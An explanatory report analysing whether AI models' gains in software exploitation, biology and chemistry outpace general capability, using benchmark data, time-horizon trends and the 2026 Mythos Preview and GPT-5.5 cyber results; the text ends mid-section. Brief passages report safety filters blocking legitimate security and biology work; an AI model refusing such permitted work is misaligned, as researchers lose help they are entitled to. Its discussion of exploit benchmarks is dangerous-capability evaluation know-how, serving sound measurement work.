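# Why AI capability gains might concentrate in hazardous domains such as software exploitation and biology

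## The question and the background it needs

As AI models improve at ordinary work such as programming and scientific analysis, they also improve at tasks that could cause great harm, especially breaking into software and assisting with dangerous biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of that model's training, but the model still improved substantially on them.

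Anthropic is an American AI company, Claude is its family of language models, and Opus 5 is a Claude model released in July 2026. In the release announcement, Anthropic states as fact that Opus 5's cyber skill improved as part of a general gain in capability. The *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, calls general improvement only the "likely" source of the skill. Anthropic had hedged in much the same way about Sonnet 5, a less capable model. The company knows what it trained on, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it is still an inference about the cause.

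Hazardous domains are fields in which expert help could enable mass harm, such as software exploitation, biology and chemistry. Do AI models improve faster in these fields than in others, or is their progress there just part of a general improvement? The answer affects how early a developer can foresee danger and what it should monitor in the meantime.

### How developers build and test a model

A model like Claude is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Its skills come from a training procedure, not from hand-written instructions. The procedure shows the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this process as a series of stages, two of which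 matter most here.

Pretraining is the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A model predicts a chemistry textbook better if it has learned some chemistry, and computer code better if it has learned some programming. Much of the training text comes from the public internet. Developers clean it first and can remove passages that contain dangerous knowledge, but they aim for breadth at this stage.

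Post-training is later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. A developer may show the model worked examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can reflect human raters' preferences or, for mathematics and programming, come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) credited many of the biggest gains of the preceding twelve months to post-training, particularly reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

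The difference between the two stages affects how to interpret Anthropic's statement about Opus 5. The company trained the model on public internet text, other datasets and text generated by other models, which may have included material about security. Leaving out cyber tasks therefore most plausibly means that Anthropic did not train the model on security exercises.

After training, developers build the model into a product and often add filters that block harmful requests or answers, so the model may be able to do things that customers can't get it to do. Evaluators who want to measure the model's own ability have to switch the filters off, as Anthropic did when it tested how well Opus 5 could exploit software.

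Most of the evidence about models' ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that evaluators can compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, is a collection of real software problems. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best models solved almost none of them at the beginning of 2024, about 40% late that year and over 60% by mid-2025.

Scores like these can overstate what a model can do, since it may be partly reciting if the questions were in its training data. One analysis of SWE-bench Verified found that models' output overlapped word for word with the benchmark problems by up to 35%, against 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. In another study, reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) lost as much as 65% of their performance when researchers rephrased the questions. Scores can also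 understate what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes cases in which outside testers with better supporting software reportedly got more cyber ability out of a model than pre-release tests had shown.

### Why software, biology and chemistry

AI helps experts in many fields, and in most of them misuse can do only limited harm. Misused tax advice, for example, may cost the treasury money. Software exploitation, biology and chemistry are different because misuse could do very great harm, and a shortage of skilled people is part of what prevents it. A model that supplies the skill removes some of that protection.

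In software, the worry is mainly scale. The same program runs on many machines, so one flaw can expose all of them, and an attack that needed no human operator could run many times at once. In biology and chemistry, the worry is that a model could explain published science, adapt its advice to a particular user and help when laboratory work goes wrong, which would put weapons within reach of people without the training to make them. Experts disagree about how much this changes the actual danger. Some point out that novices would still need equipment and regulated materials, and would have to carry out difficult procedures themselves.

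Developers have acted before that dispute is settled. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards against misuse in biology or chemistry. Their testing had neither shown nor ruled out that the models could give a novice serious help in making a weapon. All three companies now have written policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger protections.

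The evidence on software, biology and chemistry is very uneven. An evaluator can give a model a real program on an isolated computer and see whether it breaks in. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, and even publishing a study of AI assistance could breach national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons. Researchers often use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria or making a pharmaceutical. Less work has been published on chemistry than on biology. Because the evidence differs so much, a finding about software does not necessarily apply to the other two fields.

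All three fields are also dual-use, meaning they can be used for protective or productive work and for harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 applies the term to both biology and cybersecurity. In some parts of security, the two uses overlap almost completely. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy proposal from October 2026, acknowledges that the abilities defenders use to find and fix flaws can also serve attackers. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle between* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, had to turn to a Chinese-built model after an American company's model refused its requests. Delangue of Hugging Face explained that filters stop a lot of legitimate security work "because analyzing an attack looks a lot like ...".

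Biology has the same difficulty. Vaccine researchers have to understand how a virus infects people, and someone who wanted to spread the virus would want to understand that too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on its model Fable 5 by about 85% because they caught too many harmless requests, but still blocked dual-use work in virology and toxicology. Toxicology raises the same problem in chemistry, because the people who keep poisons out of medicines and drinking water need to know what makes a substance poisonous.

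### Finding a flaw and using it

"Hacking" covers at least two skills. Vulnerability discovery is finding a flaw in software. Exploit development is turning a known flaw into unauthorised control or access.

Discovering a software flaw means noticing that it exists. Exploiting it means using it to get past other defenses and reach something valuable, which takes much longer and requires other skills. Finding flaws is so useful to defenders because they can fix a flaw without working out how an attacker would have exploited it.

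Unlike houses, copies of a program are identical, so a way into one copy may work on thousands of others. Software also has inner defences that many houses lack, so a flaw may let an outsider crash a program but do nothing more. ExploitBench, one of the tests in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, divides the path from reaching the faulty code to gaining full control into 16 measurable steps, and a model can get stuck at any of them.

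A model can therefore be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, at discovery but was far behind it at exploitation. Such gaps may not last. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat the newer Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the document.

### Three claims about hazardous abilities

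People who say that AI is becoming dangerous especially fast may mean any of three things:

- (a) Hazardous abilities rise along with general ability.
- (b) Hazardous abilities rise faster than general ability predicts. The name for this is concentration.
- (c) Hazardous abilities rise no faster than general ability predicts, but they cross a level that matters sooner than other abilities do.

This example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and evaluators score each model's general ability by averaging its results on many ordinary tests. They also give each model one test of software exploitation and one of contract drafting. Among the developer's earlier models, every ten-point gain in general ability came with a ten-point gain on each of these two tests.

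| | General ability | Software exploitation | Contract drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Second model | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Third model | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Level that matters | none set | 45 | 90 |

Say that a model with 45 points on the exploitation test could get an unskilled person into a hospital's network, and that a model with 90 points on the drafting test could write contracts that a law firm would send out unread. Exploitation scores rise with general ability, so claim (a) holds. To test for concentration, compare the gain that general ability predicts with the gain that evaluators observe:

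excess gain = observed gain − predicted gain

From the second model to the third, general ability predicts a gain of 10 points in exploitation. The observed gain is also 10 points, so there is no excess and claim (b) fails. Claim (c) still holds, because the third model passes the level that matters for exploitation, while drafting, improving at the same pace, will not reach its own level for another two years. Every model scores lower on exploitation than on drafting, so exploitation reaches its level first only because that level is lower.

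To outsiders, this would look like a leap. The third model can get the unskilled person into the network, which the second could not, so a newspaper could fairly report a dangerous new ability even though the underlying trend has not changed.

If the third model had scored 62 on exploitation, the observed gain would have been 22 points and the excess 12, and there would be concentration to explain. Concentration can also occur at scores too low to cause concern. A model might go from 5 to 20 on a chemistry test where general ability predicted a rise to 15, and still be far below the level, say 70, at which anyone would worry.

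Public announcements rarely separate these possibilities. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Astra as the company's first to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra would have received this designation whether its cyber skill had improved faster than its other abilities or at the same rate. The Opus 5 case is ambiguous in a similar way. The model improved at cyber tasks, but it also improved at programming, computer use and scientific reasoning, and the word "substantially" does not show which improved most. Anthropic's report is consistent with claim (a) but cannot by itself settle either of the others.

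Four explanations could account for a real or apparent concentration of capability gains in hazardous domains, and more than one may be true. First, training on ordinary tasks, such as fixing faulty code, may transfer to hazardous tasks on which nobody trained the model. Second, reinforcement learning may work best in fields with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check can show whether the model did the task, and some hazardous work may lie in those fields. Third, a model may learn most about the subjects for which its training data includes the most usable published text and code. Fourth, evaluators may test hazardous domains so much more often and thoroughly than other fields that progress there looks unusual only because it is better documented.

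## How to tell whether one domain is running ahead

The contract-drafting example used the same points for every test, but real benchmarks differ in difficulty, in length and in how easily a model can guess the answers. Ten points on one may represent far more progress than ten points on another, so comparing progress in hacking or biology with progress in other fields requires a common scale. Evaluators mostly use either a capability index, which is one number for a model's ability estimated from many benchmarks, or a time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task that a model can complete.

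### Capability indexes

The usual mathematics for an index comes from item response theory, which examiners use to design tests for people. It works with the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task 90% of the time has odds of nine to one. The theory assumes that

log-odds of success = a(θ − b)

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the right-hand side is zero and the model succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model 2.2 units above the task's difficulty succeeds about 90% of the time, and a model 2.2 units below it about 10%. If a is 3, about 0.7 units either way has the same effect, so the task divides models almost cleanly into those that can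 do it and those that can't.

Statisticians estimate all these values by finding the ones that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. An index can compare models from different years even if they took different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. The size of the unit is arbitrary. Multiple-choice tests need an extra term because a model that guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time.

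On this scale, concentration shows up as a model doing better in one domain than its general ability predicts. The prediction is based on earlier models' results in the same domain, so it already accounts for domains where AI has always done well. A single gap could be due to luck or to something unusual in one developer's training. A gap that kept widening over several generations of models, from more than one developer, would be much harder to explain in either of these ways.

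### Time horizons

Most people understand hours of work more easily than index units, which is why Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They work mostly at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

They assembled 170 tasks, from recognising which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds) to rewriting a trading program so that it runs much faster (8 hours). Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts at them, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks the typical time of the successful attempts became the task's length. Then 13 AI models tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to each model's results:

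log-odds of success = β(log h − log t)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the item-response formula again, with human time as the measure of difficulty. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

On METR's tasks β averages roughly 0.6 (with logarithms to base 2), so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should then succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, roughly fit this pattern, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

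Between 2019 and early 2025, METR found that the best models' horizon doubled every 212 days at 50% success and every 213 days at 80%. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon about five times shorter but hardly changes how fast it grows. This matters when comparing METR's figures with those of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which measures cyber horizons at 80%.

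A model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model can have a long horizon in a domain simply because the tasks there suit AI.

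Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

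But even doubling times can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a hazardous domain has a similar range where longer tasks are hardly any harder, its horizon will grow unusually fast while models pass through that range, even without an unusual gain in skill.

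### How saturation hides a lead, or invents one

Much of the published evidence is still in plain percentages, and equal gains in ability do not produce equal gains in percentages. A model that scores 50% has odds of one to one. If its odds rise ninefold, its score is 90%. If they rise ninefold again, to 81 to one, its score is about 98.8%. Each step adds 2.2 to the log-odds, but the first raises the score by 40 points and the second by less than nine. Percentage gains are also smaller near the bottom of the scale, where a ninefold rise in the odds takes a score from 1.2% to 10%.

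Suppose four successive models take a general test and a harder hacking test, and each model's odds of success on both tests are nine times its predecessor's.

| | General test | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 1.2% |
| Second model | 50% | 10% |
| Third model | 90% | 50% |
| Fourth model | 98.8% | 90% |

The two abilities grew at the same rate throughout, even though hacking seems to lag badly at first and leap ahead later. Between the first and second models, hacking gained about 9 points while the other ability gained 40. Between the third and fourth, hacking gained 40 points and the other ability about 9.

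Percentage scores can hide a real lead in the same way. If scores on a test of the hazardous domain rise from 90% to 99.5% while scores on a general test rise from 50% to 90%, the hazardous domain has gained more in log-odds (3.1 against 2.2), even though its gain in percentage points is smaller (9.5 against 40).

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near its maximum that it no longer separates models. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, saturated quickly. GPT-4 scored 39% on it in late 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. The next model could gain at most eight points, however much better it was.

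Converting percentages to log-odds helps in the middle of the range but much less near the top. On a 100-question test, one mistake gives odds of 99 to one and two give 49 to one, so a single question, possibly one with a wrong answer key, halves the odds. Time horizons have a similar limit, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Reliable measurement at these levels requires harder tests.

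### General ability and hazardous knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct early test of whether hazardous knowledge follows general ability. In *Safetywashing*, they examined which AI safety benchmarks measure something distinct and which mostly measure how capable a model is. One of the benchmarks was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which tests knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

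They first built a general score from the results of 27 base models (which have had only pretraining) and 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in areas such as common sense, mathematics and medicine. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted combination of benchmarks along which models differ most. This combination accounted for 78% of the variation among the base models and 71% among the chat models, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

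Ren and colleagues then compared how the general score and WMDP ranked the chat models. The correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge was 87.5% for biology, 86.0% for cybersecurity and 81.1% for chemistry. The paper reports these figures as negative because it counts more hazardous knowledge as less safety. Hazardous knowledge correlated about as strongly with the amount of computation used in training. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing.

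This is good evidence for claim (a), that hazardous abilities rise with general ability. Chemistry, which gets little coverage elsewhere, also fits the pattern. However, all the models are from 2024 or earlier, and WMDP tests what a model knows rather than whether it can break into a computer or help in a laboratory.

The result leaves claim (b) open, because a correlation of rankings doesn't measure the size of the gains. Suppose four models have general scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70 on some index, and hazardous scores of 10, 12, 20 and 60. The general scores rise by 10 each time, while the hazardous scores rise by 2, then 8, then 40. This is a clear case of concentration, yet the correlation is 100%, because both scores put the models in the same order. It would also be 100% if the hazardous scores had risen by one point each time.

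The wide range of models adds to the problem, since Ren and colleagues' chat models ranged from one with half a billion weights to some of the strongest open models of the day. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between weak and strong models, and a modest recent lead in one domain among the strongest models would barely lower it.

Performance in one domain could also depart from the general trend. The general score left 22% to 29% of the variation unexplained, some of it noise and some of it presumably real differences in what models are good at. Kwa and colleagues found that, after accounting for each task's length and each model's overall ability, models' unexpectedly good or bad results still correlated at 0.40 on average from one model to another. AI models evidently share strengths and weaknesses that a single number doesn't capture. An overall correlation can't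 show whether hacking or biology is among the shared strengths, or whether that strength is growing. Answering those questions requires examining the variation that the general score doesn't explain.

### How uneven progress is in ordinary fields

To judge whether a hazardous domain is unusual, we need to know how much ordinary domains differ. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons in several fields from existing benchmarks and data. Many benchmarks publish only a model's overall score, so METR often had to assume β and find the horizon that would produce that score.

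| Field | Time horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, one that doubles every six months grows fourfold, and Tesla's grew about 1.5-fold. A cyber horizon that doubled every three or four months would not have stood out among these domains. Computer use was about two years behind but was not falling further behind.

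Doubling times in different fields are comparable only if they cover the same period. The time horizon on METR's own suite doubled every seven months over the whole period from 2019, but about every four months from 2024. Someone who compared a recent cyber doubling time with the seven-month average would conclude that cyber was ahead, even if it had only sped up along with everything else.

METR calls the individual estimates noisy, and some of the human times are very rough. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 contest problems. For a programming benchmark, he relied on his memory of how long such puzzles took him when he was preparing for job interviews. The sample probably also overrepresents fields where AI improves quickly, because benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and because people may tend to build benchmarks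 where they expect progress soon. Comparing hacking with fields where progress is slower and harder to measure could make it look more exceptional. METR included no test of dangerous capabilities, though it listed two as candidates for later work, one on software flaws and one on biology protocols.

METR's later work has begun to cover tasks on which models improve more slowly. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving fast on tasks where a program could check the answer and were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. The models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

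Unevenness shows up within a single occupation too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated success rate between August and mid-October as 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The odds of success differ by a factor of about 11. Neither task is hazardous, and nobody would think the gap needed a special explanation. Likewise, it is not surprising in itself if a model is much better at finding software flaws than at drafting contracts.

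The choice of scale also matters when comparing OpenAI's figures over time. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The two gains are almost identical in percentage points, at 23 and 22, but the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, by a factor of 3.6 compared with 2.9. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents to do, so neither gain reliably measures the change in ability.

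### Hazardous tasks inside the general measure

General ability and hazardous ability are often measured by the same tests, although the discussion so far has assumed separate ones. METR describes its tasks as primarily software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its methods page doesn't give the share of each, but cybersecurity's share is clearly high for some task lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 of the tasks then in the suite would take a person between one and four hours, the range of the best models' horizons for most of that year. Going by the published descriptions, most tasks of about that length were either machine-learning exercises or capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

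A little algebra shows what the overlap does. Let s be the share of security tasks in a general score, H the model's score on them and O its score on everything else. The general score is then sH + (1 − s)O, and the lead that an evaluator sees is

H − general score = (1 − s)(H − O)

If 30% of the tasks in a general benchmark are security tasks, a true 10-point lead in security over other tasks looks like 7 points when the security score is compared with the overall score. If 80% are, it looks like 2. This overlap makes a lead look smaller but can't create one, at least when both scores use the same scale and the same kind of security task.

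It also makes developers harder to compare. The critique notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours long, most of which were security contests, and suggests that Anthropic may have been holding back on security training. If so, a gap in one hazardous skill lowered the model's score on a time horizon meant to measure general ability. This explanation is a guess, and six tasks is a very small sample.

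METR staff defended part of the method in the comments. One pointed out that fitting quite different curves to the same results still gives an exponential trend. But an author of the original study agreed that the limited number and range of tasks are among the main reasons people read too much into the horizons. The uncertainty for individual models is also large. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

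General capability scores also partly measure biology and chemistry. GPQA contains questions in both subjects, and Ren and colleagues' general score included a medical exam. If a model improved only in the life sciences, its general score would still rise a little.

To test whether security is ahead, evaluators can recompute general ability without the security tasks, and they can do the same for biology and chemistry. Removing tasks makes the estimate of general ability less precise. In the suite that METR used in 2025, leaving out the security tasks would have removed most of the tasks between two and four hours long. METR has since enlarged the suite.

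## What the measurements show for software exploitation

Researchers have measured AI's hacking ability with time horizons and a capability index. Until early 2026, the time horizons grew no faster for hacking than for ordinary software work. In April 2026, two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better at hacking than the trend predicted. It is harder to tell whether they had just improved at everything.

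### Growth before April 2026

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) applies METR's time-horizon method to self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The institute timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

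Each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how much a model can think and try. The cap is low compared with the up to 100 million tokens the institute allows in its tests on simulated networks. Keeping it constant makes models from different years comparable. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon for them.

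In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any single model moved that figure only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. For comparison, the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data over the same period. A doubling time converts to yearly growth like this:

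growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

The cyber horizon was therefore growing about 5.9-fold a year and the software horizon about 7.2-fold.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found slower growth in a study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

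| Data | Field | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AI Security Institute | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Hacking was not ahead of software on any of these figures. METR's doubling time since 2019, about seven months, was also shorter than Lyptus's 9.8 months. The differences since 2024 are small and could be noise. So the time horizons from before April 2026 fit claim (a), that hacking ability rises along with general ability, but don't support claim (b), that it rises faster.

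The token cap could be hiding a lead, though. Recent models benefit most from larger token budgets, so a fixed cap limits them more than older models and makes growth look slower. In Lyptus's results, GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At Lyptus's recent rate of growth, that difference equals about ten months of progress. METR's own suite also includes hacking exercises, which makes the comparison less clear.

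Horizons from different studies can't be joined into one trend. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported a doubling time of roughly five months, close to the later estimates, but a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of June 2025. Lyptus's figure for the best models of February 2026 was about three hours. Joining those two points would give a doubling time of less than two months, which neither study found. Much of the difference between the two horizons comes from the set-up, since Peters gave models a single shot at each task.

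### The jump in April 2026

The institute found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its trend for the best models. Six tasks in its suite take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. At the February rate of growth, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have become about 40 minutes by the time the two new models appeared. The trend for the best models was somewhat higher than that, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its day.

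The suite can't show by how much, because both models had nearly saturated it and its longest task takes 12 hours. Few of the six longest tasks have timed human attempts. The institute couldn't tell whether the two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gives a better idea of the size of the jump in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including new ones hard enough to separate the strongest models, into one index. It then fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025 and worked out how many months later the line would have reached each new model's score. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

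A blog post from May 2026, *How good is Mythos?*, had found almost no jump. It pooled the cyber results then available and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. The two models looked evenly matched at the time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks. According to the institute, no model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

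Most of the disagreement arises because people used different tests and different versions of the model. Some early results came from a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The post's best evidence against a jump was CyberGym, a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. However, Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated because some of its tasks are badly specified.

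Epoch AI's estimate is therefore more convincing, at least for exploitation. But it depends heavily on four sets of tests on which Mythos Preview made especially large gains. Anthropic helped develop one of these and ran its own models on two others. The wide interval, from 3 to 13 months, fairly reflects the estimate's dependence on a few tests.

### Was Mythos Preview ahead in everything?

The excess lead, meaning Mythos Preview's lead in hacking minus its lead in general ability, measures concentration. A seven-month lead in hacking would not be concentration if the model were also seven months ahead in general ability.

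Mythos Preview has no official score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general index, so *How good is Mythos?* estimates one from Anthropic's published benchmark results. The estimate is 160.35, about one month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed programming benchmark with a better one and adding a few benchmarks that the index leaves out raises the estimate to 161.5, two months ahead of trend, with a range from 0.3 to 4.5 months ahead.

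A much larger general lead is hard to reconcile with later scores. On Epoch AI's trend line, a model seven months ahead in early April would have scored about 168. The highest score Epoch AI had recorded by the beginning of September was 162.48, for Claude Fable 5, from June.

Anthropic's own version of the index gives a different result. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an article about Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as placing the model 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year, which is a lead of about five months. *How good is Mythos?* estimates a lead of five to seven months from Anthropic's chart.

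The two answers differ mainly because Anthropic's trend line covers only its own models, which had been behind the industry. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly four months behind the trend for all developers at release, and Opus 4.6 was nearly two months behind. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's own trend was therefore catching up with the industry. Epoch AI's cyber index includes models from many developers, so it should be compared with the general trend for all developers.

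GPT-5.5 does have an official score, 158.67, which by the same calculation put it about 1.2 months behind the general trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version that OpenAI released on the same day, scored 161.71 and was about 1.3 months ahead.

| Comparison | Lead in hacking | Lead in general ability | Excess lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, trend for all developers | 7 months | 1 to 2 months | 5 to 6 months |
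| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own trend | 7 months | 5 to 7 months | 0 to 2 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 months | −1.2 months | About 4 months |
| GPT-5.5, using the general score of GPT-5.5 Pro | 3 months | 1.3 months | Under 2 months |

The best estimate for Mythos Preview is an excess of five or six months, which counts as concentration, but this estimate is very uncertain. If the errors in the two leads are independent, the plausible range is from roughly zero to about a year. With the low cyber estimate in *How good is Mythos?*, there is no excess.

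Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public, while the trend lines use the general release dates of other models. This inflates both of Mythos Preview's leads by the same number of months, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

The excess may also come from a strength particular to Anthropic's models. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better at software engineering than their general scores predict. The same strength may make a Claude model unusually good at exploiting software. GPT-5.5, from another developer, also has a positive excess, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. But settling the question would take a gap that widens over several generations, and these are two models from one month.

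### Exploiting flaws and finding them

The case for a jump is strongest for exploit development. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two benchmarks released in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, test whether a model can build a working exploit for a flaw that developers have since fixed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of 41 cases. No other model did so with the same supporting software, though one did twice with a proprietary set-up.

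On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The odds of success were about 12 times higher. Unlike ExploitBench, ExploitGym's standard test switches off common security protections, so the 157 successes overstate what the model could do against well-protected software.

Cheng and colleagues also report a much shorter doubling time, 0.7 months, for the total simulated money that models could steal from financial programs. This figure is less useful because the total comes from only 12 programs, and one valuable program can raise it enormously. The total also reflects how much money was at stake as well as how good the models were, so its doubling time can't be compared with one for task length.

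The evidence is much weaker for vulnerability discovery. When Epoch AI reviewed it in June, every benchmark for finding flaws in source code was saturated. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed. In April the count was 142% above its 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. In June it reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

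The number of flaws that people find depends on how hard they look as well as on how good their tools are. In simple terms,

flaws found = money spent looking × flaws found per dollar

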